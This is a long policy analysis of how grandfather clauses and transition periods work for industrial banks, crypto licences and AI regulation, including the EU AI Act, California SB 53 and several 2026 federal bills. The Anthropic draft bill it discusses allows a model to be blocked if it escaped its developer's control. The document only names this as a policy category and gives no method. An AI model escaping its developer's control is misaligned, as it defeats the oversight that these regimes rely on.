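Approvals of industrial banks stayed rare after the freeze. The FDIC conditionally approved Ford's and GM's on 22 January 2026, the fourth and fifth since 2006, according to S&P Global. It approved one for the investment firm Edward Jones in February. Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026) adds the carmaker Stellantis, so the agency approved more industrial banks in the first half of 2026 than in the previous nineteen years.

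| Applicant | First applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Jones | July 2020 | Withdrew October 2022, reapplied April 2025, approved February 2026 |
| GM | December 2020 | Withdrew June 2024, reapplied January 2025, approved January 2026 |
| Ford | June 2022 | Approved January 2026 |
| Stellantis | February 2025 | Approved by June 2026 |
| Nissan | June 2025 | Withdrew August 2026 |

The main change between Ford's application and its approval three and a half years later was in who ran the FDIC, while the law on who may own these banks stayed the same. In July 2025, under the second Trump administration, the agency dropped a proposed rule that would have required applicants to prove they were independent of their parent companies, according to American Banker's *FDIC clears way for Stellantis ILC charter*. Stellantis applied shortly after that administration took office and waited less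 than half as long as Ford.

The approvals come with conditions that replace part of the supervision these owners avoid. Edward Jones's bank must keep capital equal to at least 9% of its assets, and its owner must provide funds if the bank needs them, according to the FDIC (2026). The minimum for Stellantis's bank is 15%. Regulators normally regard a bank as well capitalised at 5%. A high minimum makes a failure less likely to cost the insurance fund money, but it also reduces what the bank earns on each dollar its owner puts in.

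Small banks still oppose these charters. Their trade association, the Independent Community Bankers of America, expressed serious concern about the decisions on Ford and GM (Independent Banker, *FDIC approves ICBA-opposed ILC applications for Ford, GM*, 2026). The association has a commercial interest because its members would compete with the new banks for deposits, but it also makes the regulators' argument about risk to the financial system. PayPal and the lender Affirm have also applied. Nissan withdrew its application after reviewing the plan's "scope, timing and requirements" in a difficult financial year (Sanneh, *Nissan pulls ILC application*, 2026).

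### What statutes and applications leave out

These histories are good evidence that exemptions last. In 2009 the Treasury proposed ending the exemptions for industrial loan companies, thrifts and several smaller groups. Congress instead imposed the temporary freeze in 2010 and ordered the GAO to study the matter. The Federal Reserve proposed ending exemptions again in 2016, with several years for the owners to adapt, but in 2026 the FDIC was admitting new industrial loan companies. The exemptions that did end, such as the one for companies tied to old investment companies, did so because Congress wrote an end date into the law.

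These legal histories are also fairly good evidence about lobbying, though they show who benefited from a clause more clearly than who asked for it. A clause that fits two firms, with a cut-off date two years before the Act, looks like the work of somebody who knew those firms' business. But the same wording could also reflect a general wish to let investment banks join the system without breaking up their operations, which is the usual argument for protecting past investment.

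Toyota had a bank and Ford did not, but the record does not show whether Toyota's customers paid less for their car loans as a result. The two companies differ in their credit ratings, buyers and discounts, and a cheaper loan can come with a more expensive car. The GAO had to rely on market shares when it considered what would happen without the exemptions. In 2011 the 57 exempt institutions other than thrifts held less than 1% of the assets of insured banks, so the GAO expected little effect on credit overall. Many of the commercial owners said they would sell their banks. Some exempt institutions warned that this would leave lending in fewer hands, which is plausible in a niche such as store credit cards even if the national effect is tiny.

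The entrants that the law kept out are even harder to count. The FDIC has a file on Nissan because Nissan applied, but it has none on a retailer whose lawyers advised against applying during the freeze. Even the number of commercial incumbents is uncertain. The GAO classified a company as commercial if finance brought in less than 15% of its revenue, so General Electric counted as a financial company. The GAO could not classify the owners of 14 of the 57 institutions.

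### Crypto licences in New York and Europe

Firms are easier to count when a new licensing regime covers an existing industry, because they have to apply, leave or break the law by a known date. On 24 June 2015, New York introduced the BitLicense, a licence for cryptocurrency businesses such as bitcoin exchanges. Firms already serving New Yorkers had 45 days to apply, and those that did could continue operating until the state's financial regulator decided. Newcomers could not start until they had a licence.

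The regulator received 22 applications in the first round, and about ten companies announced that they would stop serving the state. New York had no register of crypto firms before the rule, so nobody can say what share of the industry either figure represents. The regulator was slow to grant licences. The payments company Circle received the first in September 2015, Ripple the second in June 2016, Coinbase the third in January 2017 and the Japanese exchange bitFlyer the fourth that November. Two other exchanges, itBit and Gemini, had taken a separate route in 2015 by obtaining trust company charters.

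Incumbents lost much less by waiting than entrants did. Coinbase served New York throughout the year and a half before its approval, while a new exchange would have earned nothing there until its review ended. The longer a regulator takes, the more this kind of transition resembles an exemption. In 2020 New York softened the effect by offering conditional licences to entrants that worked with an existing licence holder. These let entrants start sooner but made them depend on an incumbent. PayPal got the first one, in partnership with Paxos (formerly itBit).

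The firms that left varied in size and in their objections. For small firms, the expense alone could be decisive. The exchange Bitstamp put the cost of its application at about $100,000, including legal fees and staff time. That would be a tenth of the money of a start-up that had raised $1 million, but little more than a thousandth of the $75 million that Coinbase had raised that January. Kraken, already a major exchange, left because it found the terms unacceptable, and it later became one of the largest in the United States. ShapeShift, which let people swap currencies without opening an account, objected to collecting customers' personal details because it thought holding the data was dangerous. A regulator concerned about money laundering would consider it a safety problem not to collect them.

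Bitfinex, another exchange that left, lost about 120,000 bitcoins to hackers in 2016. Supporters of the licence can also point to FTX, which never had permission to serve New York and whose collapse in 2022 cost customers worldwide billions of dollars. But Coinbase, which had a licence, agreed in 2023 to pay New York a $50 million penalty for weak controls against money laundering. These cases show that the licence removed some firms for reasons that had little to do with safety, but they include too few licensed and unlicensed firms to show whether it selected safer companies on average.

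The European Union gave its incumbents longer. Its regulation on markets in crypto-assets began to apply to exchanges and similar services on 30 December 2024. Firms that were operating lawfully before then could carry on until 1 July 2026 or until a regulator granted or refused them a licence, whichever came first. Newcomers needed a licence from the start. Member states could shorten the period. The Netherlands allowed six months, Germany twelve and France the full eighteen.

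In January 2026, less than six months before the deadline, France's financial markets regulator said that about 90 registered crypto firms still had no European licence. About 30% of them had applied, 40% did not intend to, and the rest had not told the regulator their plans. So at least 36 of the 90 were on course to leave the market without any authority having judged them unsafe. Some may have been dormant, too small to justify the expense, or aware that their applications would fail.

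Adding up such figures across Europe would overstate the number of firms that left. The old registrations were national, while one new licence is valid in every member state. A company that was registered in five countries and now holds one licence would count as five firms before and one after, although it never stopped trading. Mergers would also reduce the count. To measure the loss of competition, a researcher would have to follow each company by name and record its number of customers. To judge safety, the researcher would also have to separate firms that a regulator refused from those that never applied, because only a refusal comes with an official finding about the firm.

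## What current AI laws and bills say about models already released

No American statute yet requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model, nor do the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. For a model already in use, these laws mostly determine whether the developer must test it, report on it and publish a safety plan. The US government has nevertheless forced released models offline, and several bills in Congress would give officials legal authority to stop a model.

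### Extra time and an open-ended exemption in Europe

Article 111 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers AI models and systems already on the market when the Act's rules began. It treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, differently from high-risk systems, which do particular jobs that can seriously affect people's lives, such as sorting job applications or judging who can repay a loan.

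Developers of new general-purpose models have had to follow the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, they must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents. A developer that put a model on the European market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The advantage amounts to less than two years, because the European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. Suppose one company released a model in July 2025 and a rival released one that September. The rival had to comply at once but risked no fine for its first eleven months. The first company risks no fine until August 2027, only a year later than its rival, and by then its model will be two years old and may have few users left. The extra time also applies to the model,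 not the company, so a company that released one model before the cutoff and another after it has to follow the rules for the newer one.

Article 111 does not specify any change to a general-purpose model that would end its extra time to comply. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat anything a developer does to a model after its main training run as work on the same model. On that reading, a company could keep improving a model from early 2025 without losing the extra time, whereas a new model it trained from scratch would have to comply immediately. A different company that adapts the model becomes the developer of a new one if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

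Under the guidelines, a small exemption will remain after the 2027 deadline. Developers of older models will not have to retrain them or reconstruct lost records of the training data if that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, as long as they disclose and justify the gap.

Article 111 of the EU AI Act contains a true grandfather clause for high-risk systems. In the 2024 text, a system on the market before 2 August 2026 is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption has no end date for private users. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and the EU's own large databases for borders, visas and policing must comply by the end of 2030. The Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply to both old and new systems.

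The modification trigger is hard to apply. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the maker foresaw the change in its original assessment of the system. The maker of an exempt system never had to do that assessment, so there may be nothing to compare the change with.

Suppose a recruitment tool runs on a general-purpose model from 2025. If switching to a better model counts as a significant change, the vendor has a reason to keep the old one, much as owners of exempt power plants put off improvements. Software usually changes much faster than boilers, so this exemption should shrink sooner, unless vendors hold back changes to preserve it.

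In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies would rely on were late. The rules would take effect by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The cut-off date for exemption would move with the rules, so a sixteen-month delay would also exempt every high-risk system launched during those months, most of them indefinitely. Kaplow warned about combining delay and exemption in this way.

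According to the proposal, if one unit of a product is lawfully on the market before the cut-off date, the exemption lets the maker go on selling identical units after that date. Most law firms read the American exemption for foreign-made routers in the same way.

### How the American states treat old models and small developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Some of their duties apply to the company itself, and others apply when it launches a model.

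Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the safety framework the core requirement of SB 53. Each large developer must publish this company-wide plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. Because the plan covers the whole company, it applies to the developer's existing frontier models as well as new ones.

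A developer must publish a report on a frontier model's uses, limits and risks when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. In California, a model already on sale in December 2025 needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it. This is in effect a grandfather clause, but a narrow one, because the developer must still cover the model in its framework and report serious incidents.

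California's law does not define "substantially modified". A developer may update a model many times a year, so the law's effect depends heavily on how officials and companies interpret the term. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The states lighten the burden for small developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and use revenue only to decide who is a "large" frontier developer. The line in California is $500 million a year. Three hypothetical companies show how this works there:

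| Company | Annual revenue | Largest training run | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | $10 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Framework, launch reports, incident reports |
| Start-up with a frontier model | $100 million | 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Launch reports, incident reports |
| Start-up with a smaller model | $100 million | 5 × 10²⁵ operations | None of these |

Like other exemptions for small firms, this is the reverse of a grandfather clause, since it favours newcomers. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build, because a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing counts as small.

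An early federal draft would have spared small companies more completely. Six members of the House of Representatives released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have applied a $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer, so a company below that line would not have counted as a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

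### How two released models went offline

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The federal government later opposed even the states' attempts to regulate them. In keeping with that opposition, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models and stated that its provisions did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

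The order came after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in April. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department applied export controls on 12 June to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Such controls normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, but here the public lost access to both models.

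This is the opposite of grandfathering. Anthropic had broken no published rule by releasing the models, yet it got no transition period. By contrast, the owner of a nonbank bank in 1987 could keep it, and the makers of unapproved drugs usually had years before the FDA acted. The controls could take effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and had not published their weights.

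On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to release the model broadly.

In early August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", the last step that the June order required. It did not publish the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers models that were already on sale. That would depend largely on how officials define a frontier model. The Center for American Progress describes one as a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Under such a definition, a model drops out of coverage once its rivals overtake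 it, whereas a model above a fixed threshold of computing power stays covered.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline applies to companies, so a developer can't avoid it by pointing to the age of its models.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

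The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps together create a licensing regime, even though no single step does. In its account, the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI may have agreed to a request, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models offline. Hashim and colleagues similarly say that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

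The government says its programme is voluntary, and the June order supports this. No published rule requires developers to submit a model. The export controls were formally a separate decision about two models, one of which had prompted the order. Even the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Its main objection is that nobody outside the government can check such decisions. Officials could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's release while allowing a competitor's. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court since February over whether the company is a "supply chain risk", which makes it harder to know whether the June controls were about security alone.

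The legal case for calling this licensing is weak, because no published rule makes it unlawful to release a model without approval. The practical case is stronger, but it depends on what happened to two companies in a single month. One lost its models, and the other waited twelve days for the government to agree to a full launch. The practical case would be much weaker if a developer released a comparable model without asking the government and faced no consequences.

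The present arrangement also lacks the assurance, which most licensing regimes provide, that a product may stay on sale unless the authority withdraws permission under known rules. The White House's agreement to a launch in July gives the developer no published protection against controls in August. A released model therefore has no legal status comparable to that of an exempt power plant or an authorised router.

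### What the FRONTIER Act would require of existing models

Members of Congress have since written bills that would replace this practice with law. Of these, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers existing models in the most detail, although it has no separate provision for them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

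The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states and divides developers into three groups. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion developing AI. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Each group also has the duties of the groups below it.

| Duty or power in the July text | Developers | Does it cover an old model that has not changed? | Start |
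|---|---|---|---|
| Report when launching a model | All frontier developers | No | No separate date |
| Safety framework with a yearly compliance audit | Large | Yes | One year after enactment |
| Yearly filing with the Commerce Department | Large | Yes | One year after enactment |
| Ongoing checks by a licensed outside body | Very large | Yes | One year after the first such body is available |
| Emergency order to suspend a model | All frontier developers | Yes | No separate date |

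Whether a duty applies to old models depends on its wording. A developer's safety framework must apply to "each frontier model", whatever its age. A large developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current filing, so one that is still running a model from 2025 needs a filing. The launch report is due only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model, so an unchanged old model never needs one.

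The developer files a statement of who it is, who owns it and whom to contact, and pays a fee. The filing is not a licence, because the bill gives officials no power to reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A large developer that fails to file would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification. The term means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are a new feature, a new option for users to fine-tune the model, and the release of a model's weights. Oddly, the examples omit further training, which can change what a model is able to do. Officials would have 180 days to write more exact criteria, which could include further training.

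A company that is already large when the bill becomes law would have a year to publish its framework, while one that becomes large after that first year would have 90 days. This advantage for incumbents is probably minor, since the later company could see the requirement coming for at least a year.

The spending test only partly closes the gap that the states leave for rich start-ups, because a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending limits to count as large. A laboratory that spends $5 billion on research and has no customers would have to publish a report if it launched a frontier model, but it wouldn't need a framework or an audit.

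A more serious weakness is that officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The bill requires them to consider more efficient training methods, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power. An old, inefficiently trained model could therefore remain covered while a newer and more dangerous one, trained just below the threshold, would not be.

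According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary has an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90, and the Secretary can renew the final order only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

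Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text would have barred states from adding frontier safety duties in the areas it covers, and the summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still lets the government block dangerous models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

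### The other federal proposals

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not government staff, would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues do not report when the requirement would start or what would happen to models already on sale. If it applies only at release, earlier models would be exempt even without a grandfather clause.

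Approval also means less if the agency lacks the staff and tools to keep up. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a different proposal, which required testing before release. It notes that the evaluator could not block a model, and that developers could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy as saying that companies should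 show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". That principle doesn't settle how to treat systems already in wide use.

The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve. That limit would apply only to future models. The draft's liability rule would make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Since models already released can take such actions, the rule could cover them too, unless the final text limits it to later releases.

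Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

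Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it would be under the FRONTIER Act. They also criticised the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting the power to suspend models, since two of its own were suspended in June, but requiring court approval would also protect its competitors.

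Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing another bill, with a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in court. The senators had published no text by mid-September.

| Law, practice or proposal | Approval before release | Power to stop a model | Start | Models already released |
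|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Commission can require withdrawal | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (2024 text) | Assessment of compliance, in most cases by the maker | National authorities can require withdrawal | August 2026 | Exempt until a significant design change; public-sector systems must comply by August 2030 |
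| California SB 53 | No | No | January 2026 | Framework applies; launch report only after a substantial modification |
| US federal practice | Officially no | Export controls | June 2026 | Two models lost public access |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No | Commerce Secretary, for 45 and then 90 days | Mostly one year after enactment | All duties except the launch report |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests and standards | Commerce Secretary | Emergency power almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | Not reported |
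| MONITOR Act | Yes | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Not reported | Court could stop use as well as release |

The proposals differ most clearly in how they would handle a repeat of 12 June, when officials wanted to stop models that people were already using. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act first, but the Secretary would have to state the reasons and defend them at a hearing, and the order would expire. Anthropic's draft would require the Secretary to persuade a judge before the model went offline. Each text makes its own procedure the only one available for risks of this kind, so officials could no longer use export controls instead. The difference matters most when a danger appears suddenly, because even a fast court takes longer than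 an order from the Secretary.

A delay before a law takes effect could create unintended exemptions. If the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 March 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this wait the bill's biggest problem because AI advances so quickly. If the tests apply only to models that companies release or start using after that date, everything from the previous eighteen months stays exempt, and developers have a reason to release early. If the final text also covers models that a developer continues to operate, those eighteen months are an ordinary transition period.

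## Which findings carry over to developers of closed frontier models

A closed model runs only on its developer's own servers. No law has yet exempted such models from a licensing regime, and nobody has measured what an exemption would do. Findings from other industries are a guide only where the conditions that produced them also hold for closed models.

### How long an exemption would stay valuable

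Many exempt coal boilers ran for decades longer than Congress expected, partly because electricity from an old boiler is as good as electricity from a new one. An old AI model, by contrast, has to compete with much better ones.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Between then and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record on the index. The first twelve held the record for an average of 53 days, and OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 104 days.

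A model that is no longer the most capable can still earn money, because some customers have built products on it and others like its price. But an exemption is worth nothing once a better design saves the owner more than the new controls cost. Many boilers took decades to reach that point, while a frontier model will probably reach it within a year or two. An exemption for a model is therefore likely to lose its value even if the law sets no end date.

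An exemption for companies already developing frontier models would also cover their new models, so the advantage would last as long as the company. The same would happen if a new model could inherit exempt status from an older one by being "substantially equivalent", as surgical meshes have done since 1976.

### What a wait costs an entrant

The top score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if an entrant finishes a model as good as the best on sale, then waits for approval while exempt firms keep releasing better ones, its model will launch about 14 points behind for each year of waiting.

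| Wait | Points behind | A similar gap between real models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 1 | Smaller than the uncertainty in most scores |
| 6 months | 7 | GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) |
| 18 months | 21 | o1 (December 2024) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |

A month's delay would hardly matter, but if the review took 507 days, the FDA's average for a tobacco application, the entrant would be 19 points behind. Its later models would also have to wait. With a six-month review, the entrant would have to be six months ahead of its rivals in development to match them in the market.

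These figures assume that progress continues at the same pace and that the entrant can't improve its model during the review. If progress slowed to 6 points a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning, a six-month wait would set the entrant back only 3 points. Letting the entrant keep training would also narrow the gap, but the agency would then be testing a version that the entrant no longer planned to sell. A gap in scores doesn't translate directly into lost customers, since the entrant's model may be cheaper or better at one kind of work.

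The most important assumption is that incumbents can release new models without waiting. Suppose instead that the law exempts only existing models, the best of which scores 160, and that an entrant finishes a model with the same score on the day the law takes effect. When that model goes on sale six months later, the entrant has lost six months of sales, but its model still matches the best on sale because the incumbents' newer models are under review. Much of the harm falls on the public, because without the rule the best model on sale would by then have scored 167.

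Developers would have a strong reason to release models just before the cut-off date. Coal plants take years to plan, but a developer with a nearly finished model could launch it a few weeks early by cutting its own safety tests short. Setting the cut-off date in the past would help only if developers had not expected the law.

### Which changes should end exempt status

A developer can improve a hosted model without replacing it by training it further, connecting it to new tools such as a web browser, or letting it run longer on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model's abilities depend increasingly on the software around it and the computing power used to run it. A modification trigger that covers only training would miss these improvements, while one that covers every small adjustment would be unworkable.

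| Change to an exempt model | Likely effect on risk | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of a security flaw | Usually lowers it | Keep the exemption and notify the regulator |
| Further training | May add dangerous abilities | Test again |
| New tools, such as running code | May turn existing abilities into actions | Test again |
| More thinking time, or many copies working together | May improve results with the same weights | Test again above a set limit |

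The exception for security repairs matters because a strict trigger can stop a company from making a product safer, as the FCC found with foreign-made routers.

Medical regulators have dealt with changing AI products for years. *Certified Safe* (2024), which recommends seriously considering approval rules for frontier models, reports that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. The FDA has also developed plans under which one approval covers specified later updates, but not a move to a new setting or group of patients. Updates to a general-purpose model are harder to specify in advance, because its developer can't list everything people will use it for. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology annotated, calls for clear thresholds for retesting later versions but does not propose any.

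Whether developers would patch old models to avoid review depends mainly on how long a review takes. Suppose updates can improve an exempt model by 8 points a year, while new models improve by 14 points a year but need a six-month review. After a year, the patched model is 8 points better than it was at the start, and the best newly approved model is 7 points better. New models overtake the patched one after 14 months. They would overtake it after about ten weeks with a 30-day review, and after three and a half years with an 18-month review.

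A slow review of new models would give developers a reason to put their best work into exempt models, which nobody has reviewed. Owners of exempt power plants likewise rebuilt old boilers to avoid the rules for new ones. Rebuilding a boiler rarely makes it more dangerous, but improving an AI model might.

Small updates can also add up. If a rise of 3 points since the last update ends the exemption, a developer can add 12 points in six updates of 2 points each without losing it. Comparing each version with the model as it stood on the cut-off date would prevent this.

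Officials could instead end the exemption when a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, or not to disclose them. Much of what outsiders know about these risks still comes from the developers, so a rule like this would work only if someone other than the developers ran the tests.

### Withdrawing a model that people already use

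Closed models are much easier to recall than drugs or power plants. The export controls imposed in June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, formally cut off only foreign nationals. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid compliance problems. By contrast, the FDA took more than a decade to deal with the old drugs that its panels had reviewed.

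Closed models are easy to recall, which weakens one reason for making entrants wait. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, the agency delays partly because it can't easily reverse a bad decision. An agency that can have an AI model taken offline within days risks less by approving it early.

But removing a popular model could do a lot of damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a future system with hundreds of millions of users that handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. Officials would hesitate to switch it off, much as regulators hesitated to close power plants that a region depended on. The more customers a model has, the less likely it is to be taken off the market, whether or not the law exempts it.

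Under Anthropic's draft bill, a court asked to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The test would tend to protect incumbents more than entrants, because blocking a start-up's model would inconvenience fewer people.

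Withdrawing a model also can't undo harm it has already caused. Withdrawal works well for problems that build up gradually and show in the developer's records, such as a rise in fraud, but it protects poorly against a single catastrophic misuse or the theft of the model's weights. The power to recall a model is therefore a good reason to let existing models stay on sale during a review, but only if someone has at least checked them for the most severe risks.

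### Familiarity with the evaluator

Established firms may get quicker approval even if the law exempts nobody. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* analysed 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. According to the paper, large firms got faster approval mainly because the FDA knew them from earlier applications and because it favoured the first drugs for a disease, which patients were pressing for.

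The advantage of familiarity probably carries over to AI. Leading developers already have agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for evaluating models before release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would also work with developers on its methods for measuring some of the most serious risks. An agency that has built its tests around incumbents' systems will probably need more time to test an unfamiliar one. RUSI adds that giving the government early access can protect a developer from competitors and help it win public contracts.

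It is less clear that the first AI models would be favoured as the first drugs were. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) presents a theoretical model in which early entrants get better treatment even when later ones offer a better product. Frontier models already on sale could similarly reduce public pressure to approve another. But an agency can reuse many of its tests on the next model, so a later applicant might get a quicker review than the first. A drug company, by contrast, usually has to run new trials on patients, even if its drug closely resembles existing ones.

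Familiarity could affect safety as well as speed. In theory, a firm that submits many products can expect quicker approval even if its safety record is below average. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* shows that when testing is short, bad approvals are more likely for large firms and wrongful rejections fall mostly on small ones, and that the pattern reverses when testing is long. A few weeks of testing would be short for a medicine, but it is hard to say whether it counts as short in their model. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI developers.

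### Regulating firms instead of models

Before Ball joined the White House science office, he and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers instead of individual models, which would avoid many of these problems. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

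Some argue that AI is closer to banking than to medicine in how much a product's safety depends on what its maker does later. A packaged drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of its maker's later actions, but a bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. So can a hosted model if its developer changes it carelessly or neglects security. Some risks, such as a disloyal employee sabotaging safety systems, have little to do with any particular model.

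Such a rule would largely remove the need to decide whether a model is old or new. A covered company would report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of its models, and separately before any major decision likely to increase those abilities. It could not avoid these duties by patching an old model instead of releasing a new one. The rule would apply to incumbents first and would not cover a start-up that spent $200 million a year, so it would favour newcomers.

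The proposal works better for reporting than for licensing. If a company needs approval before each release, somebody still has to decide which changes count as a release. Licensing the company instead would avoid that question, but then a licensed incumbent could launch a much more dangerous model without new approval from the agency.

A spending threshold also misses small developers. OpenAI's o1-mini was far smaller than o1 but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, so a company may not need to spend $1 billion to build something risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies. They are less worried that companies will split up to stay below the threshold, because courts and regulators can already treat linked companies as one, and a split would be obvious with only five to ten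 American companies at the frontier.

A law that regulated firms but exempted existing ones would lose these advantages. It would leave out the companies that currently pose most of the risk, and their exemption would not become less important as their models aged.

### When a developer acquires a right to its model

The US Constitution does not let the government take away property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a court is unlikely to recognise a developer's property interest in a model that does not exist yet. But developers spend a lot on design and data before training starts, and that spending could support a claim. Mark and Scher therefore recommend that the law state when any entitlement begins.

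The length of a licence affects how strong the holder's claim to it is. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university did not renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the lecturer was not entitled to a hearing, because the contract gave no right to the job after the year ended. Mark and Scher conclude that an AI licence with no end date would create an indefinite entitlement, whereas one that lapsed unless renewed would not.

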